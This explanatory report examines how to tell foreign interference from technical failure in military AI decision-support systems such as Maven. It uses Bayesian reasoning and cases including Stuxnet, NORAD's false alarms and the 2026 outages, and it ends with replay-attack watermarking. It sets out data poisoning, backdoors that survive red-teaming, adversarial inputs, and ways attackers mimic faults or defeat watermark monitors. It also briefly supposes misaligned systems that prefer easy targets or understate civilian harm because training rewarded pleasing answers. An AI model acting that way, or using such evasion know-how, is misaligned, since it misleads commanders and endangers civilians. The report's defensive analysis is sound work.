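# Telling foreign interference from technical failure in military AI, and keeping internal accountability under secrecy

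## The problem and the systems it concerns

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse information and give military staff assessments, target lists or courses of action, while a human formally decides. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the cause may be interference by another state or a technical failure, and staff may have no way of knowing which. Dominika Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) addresses this problem in the last of its seven recommendations to the alliance. Kunertova argues that NATO should keep the inner workings of its sensitive AI opaque to adversaries, so that they struggle to judge what they would lose by attacking. But NATO must also keep the "diagnostic capacity to distinguish foreign interference from technical failure", so that secrecy does not weaken its internal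 accountability.

Foreign interference means a deliberate act by another state or its agents that changes what a system takes in, contains or puts out. A technical failure is a wrong output or outage that nobody intended, whether it arises in the hardware, software, model or data. Diagnostic capacity means having the tools, records and people needed to establish why a system went wrong, and the authority to use them. Internal accountability is the ability of a state's own commanders, inspectors, courts and legislature to learn what happened and hold someone answerable.

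The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published Kunertova's report on 30 March 2026, and the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist paid for it through a 2025 grants programme. The work began with open documents and background interviews with experts. The Atlantic Council then held a closed, unclassified workshop under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Policy specialists and scholars at the workshop tested the early assumptions and helped validate the recommendations. The final step was a set of future scenarios that differ in how much AI changes warfare and how threatened adversaries feel by it.

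This is a good way to collect experts' concerns. The experts thought humans were the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. They expected adversaries to blind sensors, spread confusing misinformation, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories. These are considered opinions, but the study has no incident counts or tests of diagnostic methods to check them against. Participants were also unlikely to discuss real attacks on classified systems in an unclassified setting. Kunertova writes that complex AI systems can produce "normal accidents" (mishaps that grow out of complexity itself), which make interference hard to tell from failure. The claim is plausible, but given these limits it needs support from other sources.

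The report also gives little detail on how to build the diagnostic capacity. Its other recommendations cover parts of the task: vetting the data that goes into decision-support systems, keeping training periods separate from operational use so that staff can isolate poisoned data, and checking continuously for both deception and malfunction. It is unclear whether these measures would let anyone tell an attack from a fault.

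### What a decision-support system does

Decision support systems predate machine learning. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date them to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data. They sift raw intelligence, assemble a picture of the situation, then generate and rank options for the person who has to choose. Errors are harder to investigate in these newer systems because a learned pattern is spread across a great many numbers that no person wrote, rather than stated in a rule that an engineer can read.

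The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017. An analyst might use it to find out whether vehicles at the edge of a town belong to a military unit and, if they do, what could strike them.

US Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures, scan the imagery and put a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst checks the label. The box appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and the civilian population nearby.

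Staff can then put questions to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. A former technical chief of the programme described language models that take in thousands of detections, search for patterns over time and help to develop courses of action. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel and picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, describes this last step. After the strike, the same software can store the damage assessment.

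A commander who approves a strike proposed by an AI decision support system makes a real decision, but the system has already selected the options and calculated the estimates used to compare them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which a target is about to move. The analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer must then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

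An expert quoted in Al-Monitor (2026) called Maven "essentially an overlay" on sensor data, satellite imagery and troop information. An error that Maven displays may therefore have started in any of those sources.

Maven is also used on a large scale. Pentagon officials said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and that it helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If one strike in a thousand rested on a wrong output, investigators would receive a new case about every three days. Fewer people are also in a position to notice something odd. Probasco found that, in exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq.

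NATO has its own version. Its communications agency completed the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025 for use in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the capability as "initial" in late November, but Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* gives the same date and status as NATO does. All 32 member states have access. The system would raise an alarm if Russia moved elite airborne troops closer to the Baltic states, and it can propose options based on the nearest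 available forces, the time to strike and the fuel required, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting in The Times. If the system raised a false alarm of that kind, or failed to raise a real one, NATO would badly want to know why.

### Rival explanations for a wrong output

In the earlier example, the system listed the vehicles at the edge of the town as an air-defence unit, the commander approved a strike, and they turned out to be farm lorries. Saying "the AI failed" does not explain what happened. Wood and colleagues would avoid the word "AI" in such debates as far as possible, because it covers many kinds of system with different weaknesses. At least six explanations are possible.

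When a military AI system goes wrong, an adversary may have fed it false signals or altered the system itself. The cause may also be a technical failure, such as a dropped video feed, a software fault that attached the wrong coordinates, or a vision model meeting conditions unlike those it was trained on. Engineers call this last problem distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. In military use, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. Operators do not always notice such a decline.

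A model may work correctly and still produce a bad result because the record it relied on was out of date. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) separates failures of information from failures of the system. Its main example of bad information is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a preliminary military investigation traced to outdated targeting data. Santoro's reasoning suggests asking whether a human who consulted the same database would have made the same mistake. If so, replacing the model will not help. He also points out that "data" can mean either the material a model learns from or the inputs it receives in use, and that the two need different remedies.

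A system may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its operators intended, even though no one has tampered with it and no component has broken. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system whose training rewarded the wrong thing, so that it favours low-value targets that are easy to confirm over important ones that are not. Another might understate its estimates of civilian harm because its training favoured answers that users liked. Researchers have seen these kinds of behaviour in experiments with advanced models, but the claim that they play a role in military operations is so far an extrapolation.

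Stale data and misalignment are both technical failures in the broad sense, since nobody intends the result. They need separate entries on the list because different people would have to fix them.

A supplier can also change a system's answers by updating or replacing its model, even though the user's screen looks the same. Maven's developers treated such changes as routine. Probasco counted at least 21 companies in the effort and describes a 90-day development cycle in which firms joined and left. A much larger change came in 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude, the Anthropic language model that had supplied Maven's language functions. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other models. MeriTalk's *DOD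 Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the department confirmed it had stopped using the company's products.

The change was not simple. People familiar with the matter said the Pentagon was still using Claude in operations against Iran until the week before it announced it was halting its use, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, which carries a BBC investigation. A former defence official told the BBC that such models are not "plug and play". An investigator examining an error from that summer would have to find out which model produced it and whether anyone could still run that model. NATO's version accepts models from several suppliers, with more planned, so the same questions will come up there.

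The remaining explanation is human or organisational error. Operators trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or accept it because it fits what they already believed. Staff who rely on the system for years may lose the skill to check it. An organisation can also fail when no operator does anything unusual, for instance if it never assigns anyone to update a database.

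### Attacks and the faults they resemble

Interference itself takes several forms, and each has a natural failure that looks much like it.

| Attack | What it means | Short example | Natural failure it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Planting false or altered material in the data a model learns from or consults | An intruder relabels missile launchers as lorries in a training set | Careless labelling, or an out-of-date record |
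| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present | A model works normally until a certain marking appears, then labels allied vehicles as hostile | A rare software fault that no test happened to set off |
| Adversarial input | An input crafted to make a model err at the moment of use | A painted pattern leads a vision model to take a tank for a bus | Distribution shift, such as unfamiliar light or terrain |
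| Spoofing | Sending a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real | A transmitter imitates navigation satellites, and a drone reports the wrong position | A badly calibrated receiver, or one that picks up reflected signals |

Spoofing and adversarial inputs are easy to confuse. Spoofing makes a receiver report false data, whereas a camera pointed at the painted tank records the scene correctly and the model misinterprets it. Kunertova notes that poor labelling alone can leave a system unable to detect whole classes of objects, which is the result someone poisoning the data would want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden behaviours created by backdoors can survive standard safety measures, including exercises in which testers deliberately attack the model. A clean test record therefore does little to rule out a backdoor.

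These explanations can also overlap. If a staff officer opens a forged email that lets an intruder in, and the intruder changes a database entry, both human error and foreign interference are causes. Kunertova describes a subtler combination. Developers train military models mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier wars, and an adversary can exploit rare battlefield features missing from that data. The attack then works through a distribution shift that existed before the adversary acted. In the farm lorries example, suppose jamming cuts off the live video, the system falls back on an old record, and a tired analyst accepts it. An investigator who finds the old record has found a true cause, but will miss the jamming if the inquiry stops there.

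### What went wrong, who caused it, and who must answer

People often treat these three questions as one, but answering one may not answer the others. Asking what went wrong means looking for a mechanism, such as an altered record or a model that misread a picture. Engineers may be able to identify the mechanism without learning who was behind it. Attribution, which means naming the actor responsible for interference, needs further evidence and sometimes never comes. Santoro's division between bad information and faulty systems helps only with the mechanism. A false record may be ten years old, or an adversary may have planted it last week, and a model may err because of poor training or a backdoor.

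For Santoro, who must answer depends on the mechanism. Analysts and database managers would answer for bad information they should have corrected, and those who designed, validated and authorised the system would answer for its unexpected behaviour. He would not let an investigation close with a finding on one mechanism without examining the other. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would designate in advance a specific individual in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They observe that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems. The proposals are compatible, because a commander can answer for relying on an output while a database manager answers for the record it was based on.

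If an adversary exploited a weakness that a contractor knew about and did not fix, the adversary caused the error, but the contractor must still answer for that failure. Accountability requires knowing the cause, but the finding must also leave the unit that made the mistake or the company that built the model. The more closely an alliance guards its systems, the more easily a finding can stay inside the unit or company. Kunertova's recommendation links diagnosis to accountability with the words "so that", as if knowing the cause were enough.

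## Why an attack and a fault can look alike

To find out why a system listed farm lorries as an air-defence unit, an investigator has to reason backwards from the traces the error left, such as a label on a map, a log entry or a gap in a video feed. Usually more than one cause could have left the same traces. The investigator can then only estimate how probable each cause is, partly from facts outside the case.

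Engineers who run water plants and power grids know this problem well. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, show pressure readings from two sensors in an experimental water network. One sensor recorded an attack that caused a leak, and the other recorded an ordinary fault that resembled one. The two readings look the same to a statistical detector. They also interviewed 19 researchers and plant engineers, 18 of whom had no method for separating attacks from faults. The sample is small and dates from 2020, but the interviews also show why the distinction matters. Operators who suspect an attack may shut the plant down for hours, whereas those who suspect a fault often keep it running while a maintenance crew looks for the worn part, and either response does damage if the diagnosis is wrong.

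### Bayes' rule and base rates

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, with I for interference, F for a failure without interference and E for the evidence, it reads:

$$\frac{P(I \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid I)}{P(E \mid F)}$$

The left side is the odds of interference given the evidence. The first term on the right is the odds before considering the evidence, which come from the base rate, or how often interference occurs in general. The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence is under interference than under failure. A case with both causes, such as jamming that exposes an out-of-date record, counts here as interference.

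The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose interference plays a part in 2% of a system's serious errors, and that a symptom such as a sudden run of wrong labels in one district appears in 60% of attacks and 10% of faults. Out of 1,000 errors, 20 involve interference, and 12 of those show the symptom. The other 980 are faults, and 98 of those show it too. So of the 110 errors with the symptom, only 12, or about 11%, involve interference. Although the symptom is six times as common in attacks, a fault is still much more likely to be the explanation because faults are far more common overall.

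Now suppose investigators find an unauthorised change in the database, and such changes turn up 50 times as often in attacks as in faults. The odds of interference rise from 12:98 to 600:98, a probability of about 86%. The ratios can be multiplied only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that within attacks, and within faults, finding one does not make the other more likely. Two alarms fed by the same sensor are not independent, so multiplying their ratios would count one observation twice.

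An attacker can also lower the likelihood ratio by imitating ordinary faults. If the imitation is perfect, the symptom appears equally often in attacks and faults, so the ratio falls to 1 and the probability of an attack stays at 2%. Only the database evidence then helps, and it raises the probability to about 50%.

| Base rate of interference | After the symptom (ratio 6) | After the symptom and the database evidence (6 × 50) | Same evidence, but the attacker imitates faults perfectly (1 × 50) |
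|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 23% | 5% |
| 2% | 11% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 97% | 85% |

The table shows how much depends on the base rate of attacks, and nobody has a good figure for military AI. Well-known civilian outages suggest it is low. When the web security firm Cloudflare went down in November 2025, its chief executive suspected an attack, but the cause was a file that had unexpectedly doubled in size, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. An outage that shut all US airports in 2023 also raised fears of a cyberattack, until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

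Such examples are a biased sample, though. A suspected attack that turns out to be a fault makes a good news story, but an attack that everyone mistakes for a fault is recorded as a fault. The recorded rate of attacks therefore understates the true rate, and the gap widens as attackers get better at imitating faults. States also have more reason to attack a military targeting system than a notice board for pilots.

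The base rate can also change after the event. In late August 2026, freezers at grocery stores on at least six US military bases heated up and spoiled the food. Freezers defrost as part of their normal cycle, so this alone did not establish an attack. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack* reports that a cyberattack disrupted refrigeration at more than 350 businesses in France in October, and that by the end of the month the Pentagon was investigating the August failures as suspected sabotage. Investigators had not publicly established a cause. But the French case alone was a reason to think sabotage more likely than it had seemed in August, even if the freezers yielded no new evidence.

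### How probable is probable enough

A probability of 11% or 86% does not tell a commander what to do. That depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of interference. Acting on the suspicion is a mistake if there was no interference, so its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing is a mistake if there was interference, so its expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when p exceeds this threshold:

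$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

Suppose staff must decide whether to take the suspect system off the network. The figures are again invented, and they measure the harm of a wrong choice relative to the right one. If staff isolate the system and there is no attack, they lose some hours of service, a harm of 1. If there is an attack and they leave the system running, the attacker can go on corrupting target lists, a harm of 20. Isolation is justified when the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the 11% probability based on the symptom alone is enough.

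A public accusation against another state has a very different threshold. A false accusation might do 50 units of harm, through lost credibility and the risk of retaliation. Staying silent about a real attack might do only 5, because the victim can still repair the system and accuse later. Accusing therefore has the lower expected harm only if the probability of an attack is above 50/55, or about 91%. Even at 86%, the expected harm is about 7 for accusing and 4.3 for staying silent.

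So a staff can consistently treat an error as an attack when protecting its network and decline to call it one in public, though an outsider may see this as evasion. The thresholds also change with circumstances. If troops in contact with the enemy depend on the system, the harm from cutting it off by mistake might be 5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 20%, and the symptom no longer justifies isolation. An attacker who imitates faults perfectly keeps the probability of an attack at 2%, below even the 5% threshold, so the staff would leave the system running, which would be reasonable given their evidence.

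### Stuxnet

The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has officially acknowledged this.

The centrifuges at Natanz were fragile and used an old design. *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), by Kim Zetter, reports that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them a year because of defects and other problems. With so many ordinary failures, sabotage was easy to hide. According to Sanger, the planners of the attack hoped that Iranian engineers would blame bad parts, bad engineering or their own incompetence.

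Operators at Natanz saw centrifuges fail while their instruments showed nothing wrong. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, explains how the Stuxnet code did this. An early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the machines. It played the recording in a loop to the control room throughout the attack. A later version changed the rotors' speed. The security company Symantec found that it raised them from their usual 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for 15 minutes, let them run normally for about four weeks, and then slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. With gaps that long, an engineer would have found little to connect the breakages to events in the plant.

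Langner also points out that the attackers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them down instead. An attack that has to pass for bad luck can only do about as much damage as bad luck does. The attackers eventually exceeded that limit. According to estimates in Zetter's book, Iran replaced between 1,000 and 2,000 centrifuges over a few months around the turn of 2010, well above the usual rate. International inspectors noticed the removals but did not know the reason.

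The Iranians became suspicious of their instruments. Sanger reports that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw, a sensible way to get evidence independent of the control-room screens. But a broken display could also have caused a mismatch between the machines and the screens.

The code finally made it possible to tell the explanations apart. In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus, VirusBlokAda, examined computers in Iran that kept restarting and found the software on them. By that autumn, Langner and Symantec had worked out what it did. It searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, including motor drives from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer, and did not disrupt plants that lacked it. Mechanical wear could not explain this selectivity. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of this evidence was so large that the base rate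 hardly mattered.

Symantec later traced an early version of Stuxnet to November 2007, about two and a half years before specialists recognised the attack. They then took about five months to explain it, even with the attackers' code to study. That code had spread far beyond Natanz, and an attacker who kept it inside the plant might have stayed hidden for longer.

### The NORAD false alarms

The opposite mistake nearly happened at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, its displays showed a massive incoming Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. The National Security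 Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs these events from declassified documents.

It also quotes the later CIA director Robert Gates's account of the alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, heard by telephone at three in the morning that 250 missiles were coming, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. He was a minute away from waking President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Kimball (2019) places the calls in June 1980, during a later false alarm, so the date is uncertain.

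The lack of any detected launch was decisive, and officers rejected the warning within minutes. Satellites could detect missiles lifting off almost anywhere on Earth, and radars could pick up warheads on their way, but neither showed anything, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. That would be extremely unlikely in a real attack of 2,200 missiles, but normal if the warning came from a computer error. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough for officers to doubt the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

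Finding the cause took much longer, and the search never fully succeeded. The usual story is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive, software simulating a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, got into the live warning display by a route that no one could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not replicate the precise failure. In both accounts, the screens showed exercise data as if it were real. A decision-support system that stores both exercise and real data could fail in the same way.

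On 3 June 1980, NORAD's screens again showed incoming missiles. Its computers regularly sent out messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000", but some of the zeros had changed to twos. Officers saw 2 missiles, then none, then 200. The Black Vault, an archive of released government documents, describes this erratic count as a clue that the alarm was false. Bomber crews still started their engines. Satellites and radars again showed nothing, and commanders called off further action.

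NORAD then kept its computers running for three days to isolate the error. It recurred on 6 June and set off a second alert among the bombers. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The engineers had seen the error repeat but could not show that the chip caused it.

The cheap chip was also only part of the explanation. NORAD's system had been sending messages whose design allowed a single faulty component to turn them into warnings of a nuclear attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the task. GAO later testified that the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities was more than $16 million.

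Independent sensors are a very good check on whether a warning is true, but they give little help in explaining why a false warning appeared. In these cases, the officers on duty needed to know whether missiles were in the air, and they could check this using satellites and radars. Those sensors would also have shown no missiles if a Soviet agent had planted the false messages inside NORAD's computer. Similarly, a commander using a decision-support system might learn within minutes that a reported air-defence unit is not there, but wait months to learn whether someone planted the report.

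### Normal accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan treated the NORAD alarms as normal accidents, a term the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced in 1984 after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. These accidents are called normal because they follow from the way a system is built, not because they are frequent. The parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and the system is tightly coupled, with so little slack between steps that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) argues that deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern AI, are prone to such accidents because their processing is also opaque.

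A recent accident in US air traffic control shows how a fault can look like an attack. On 13 November 2026, a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, after an earlier attempt in October had failed. He did not know that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself, and he forced the installation through. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Another new router, in Texas, also did not work properly. Older equipment was soon receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

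Controllers saw only radar and radio cutting in and out, on both primary and backup lines, at times across 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). A common type of deliberate attack looks the same, with a flood of connection requests that overwhelms a network and takes out its backups. The FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours.

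Attacks on systems like this are hard to tell from faults for several reasons. The systems often fail on their own, which keeps the base rate of interference low. They also fail in so many ways that almost any symptom has some innocent explanation, which pulls likelihood ratios towards 1. An attacker may need to disturb only one component, after which the system itself produces the rest of the failure. And if engineers cannot reproduce a failure, as at NORAD in 1979, nobody can prove that it was innocent either. Feldman and colleagues expect that finding and exploiting such weaknesses will become a permanent feature of military strategy.

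Complexity also makes the attacker's job harder. An attacker who cannot predict how a failure will spread cannot be sure it will stay small enough to pass for an accident, or that it will do any harm at all. Stuxnet's developers seem to have known the plant they attacked in unusual detail, and their code still escaped from it.

Kunertova's claim that complexity makes interference hard to tell from failure has historical support from NORAD, where faults looked like an attack, and from Natanz, where the reverse happened. But none of these systems was a modern AI model. Because learned models are opaque, it is reasonable to expect them to make the confusion worse, though nobody has yet measured the effect.

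### The outages of November 2026

The air traffic failure was one of several in a week. Microsoft's email and office services had gone down on 11 November. On the 16th, a system outage delayed United Airlines flights and a software bug held up payments at JPMorgan Chase. Failures at Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on the 17th, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The NSA failure affected NSANet, the internal network staff use to exchange classified information.

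Many people concluded that this could not be chance. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if this was chance, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that there was "zero evidence" of malicious actors, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

Hawley's intuition is reasonable, since a cluster of failures is evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be a wave of hurried maintenance as well as a coordinated attack. In October researchers using AI had found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, that could let hackers take control of servers. Organisations rushed to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage to this work, saying that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching.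 The patching had taken down part of a classified network, and from the outside this looked like an attack.

When a flaw like this is discovered, attacks and faults both become more likely, because attackers hurry to use it and defenders hurry to close it. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. A run of outages in such a month therefore does little to show whether attacks or faults caused them.

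The patching explanation does not fit every case. Only the NSA outage has a stated link to PHP. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer, well before the PHP flaw came to light. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper line. In most of the failures, somebody was changing a system at the time, but that is a much looser connection than a single wave of patches. Publicity probably also made the cluster look bigger, since few people outside Marriott would have heard about sign-in problems on its website in an ordinary week.

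The official denials deserve different weights. Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) reports that on the evening of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no cyberattack and added "we're still working through that process". Finding no sign of an attack within a few hours is weak evidence that there was none, because a competent attacker would leave few signs that anyone could find so quickly. Bedford presented a preliminary cause on 1 December, 18 days after the failure. Even then, L3Harris emphasized an incompatibility between two types of router, while Bedford emphasized a bad installation. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy accused the company of failing to hand over network logs, which the company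 disputed.

Outsiders had less evidence about the NSA outage, which appeared to be fixed by 20 November, according to people familiar with the matter cited by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" in its statement. A government that wanted to hide an attack would also have spoken of maintenance, so the statement alone is weak evidence. Senator Mark Warner's view is stronger evidence, because he is vice chairman of the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies and, as a Democrat, has no obvious reason to protect the administration. He said the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, as quoted in Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*.

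Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who argued that Chinese hackers inside NSANet would either destroy it or sit there unnoticed, whereas this outage fell in a "muddy middle area" that looked like a failed update. He was probably right about the NSA, but his argument is weaker as a general rule. Stuxnet was designed to fall in that middle area, and for years it did moderate damage that looked like poor engineering. An attacker who knew when an agency planned to install a patch could also time an intrusion to match, so that staff would have an innocent explanation before they began to investigate.

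At least one real attack happened that month. A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system for handling publicly available intelligence. It was not clear who the hackers were or what they took.

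## Telling attacks from faults in sensors and live inputs

Control engineers design the automatic systems that keep aircraft level and pumps at the right pressure. They have studied the difference between attacks and faults more precisely than anyone else, because they can write equations for how a working machine behaves and check its readings against them. Much of this work concerns replay attacks, in which an intruder feeds old sensor readings to operators or control software, as Stuxnet did at Natanz.

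### The residual test

A monitoring program predicts each reading from the commands it has sent and the readings it has already received. The residual is the measured reading minus the predicted one:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

A healthy sensor's residual is rarely zero, because every measurement contains some random noise. But it averages zero over time and has a known standard deviation, σ. The chi-square test, which *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) describes as a standard diagnostic tool, combines the last n residuals into one number:

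$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For a healthy sensor, g averages n. With ten readings, it averages 10 and exceeds 23.2 only 1% of the time, so an engineer might set the alarm there. But if each group of ten readings takes ten seconds, that threshold would produce about 86 false alarms a day, so a real plant would need a stricter one.

If a corroded pressure gauge suddenly reads two standard deviations too high, the average of g jumps to 50 and the alarm goes off. The same happens if an intruder adds that amount to the readings of a working gauge. The test measures only the size of the error, so the alarm can't show whether anyone caused the error deliberately. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the same term in their equations for a leak, a broken sensor and a hostile command.

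A replay attack may not set off the alarm. The recording comes from a healthy plant, so it has the right average and the right amount of noise. It may differ from the program's predictions at first, but the program bases each new prediction partly on the readings it receives, so its predictions soon match the recording. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) shows that the chi-square test is then useless, unless the system is one in which small differences between the prediction and the recording grow instead of dying away.

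### Watermarking

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009 in which the controller adds a small, secret random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. A pump that should run at a steady speed, for instance, runs very slightly faster or slower from moment to moment. The monitoring program has the random sequence, so it can predict the small changes in pressure that should follow.

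If the pressure gauge is live, its readings contain these rises and falls, the prediction matches, and g stays near n. A recording contains the pump's response to the random sequence of an earlier day. The residual then includes an old response that should not be there, and it also lacks the new one that should. In a simplified case with one sensor, where s is the standard deviation of the response to the watermark, the averages are:

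$$\text{live sensor: } n \qquad\qquad \text{replay: } n\left(1 + \frac{2s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A stronger watermark makes a replay attack easier to detect but disturbs the machine more. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) tries to optimise this trade-off. The figures below are for ten readings and an alarm threshold of 23.2, assuming successive residuals are independent.

| Response to the watermark, compared with the noise | Average g during a replay | Chance of an alarm in one group of ten readings | Extra cost to control |
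|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% | None |
| Half as large | 15 | 12% | 1 unit |
| Equally large | 30 | 65% | 4 units |

In Yaghooti and colleagues' formula, the performance lost to a watermark depends on the square of the watermark's size, so doubling the watermark quadruples the loss. A water pump can probably tolerate this, but a drone hovering near a building might not.

A live gauge that reads too high by a constant amount still passes the watermark check. The watermark is a secret signal that averages zero, so the gauge's readings still rise and fall with it despite the constant error. An engineer can therefore check both the residual and the response to the watermark. If the residual is large and the response is present, the sensor is live but reads wrong. If the response is missing, the readings do not come from the machine as it is now.

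But the check shows whether readings are live, which doesn't settle whether a problem is a fault or an attack. An intruder who adds a constant to live readings passes, as the corroded gauge does, while a stuck gauge or a frozen data link fails without any attack. A log of past watermarks would help, because if today's readings respond to last Tuesday's random sequence, they are last Tuesday's readings. The replay could still be accidental, like the exercise data on NORAD's live screens, but it has far fewer innocent explanations than a large residual does.

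A well-informed attacker can also defeat the check. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* finds that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches intruders who only eavesdrop, but misses those who use what they overhear to work out how the machine responds to commands, because they can then fake the readings that those commands should produce.

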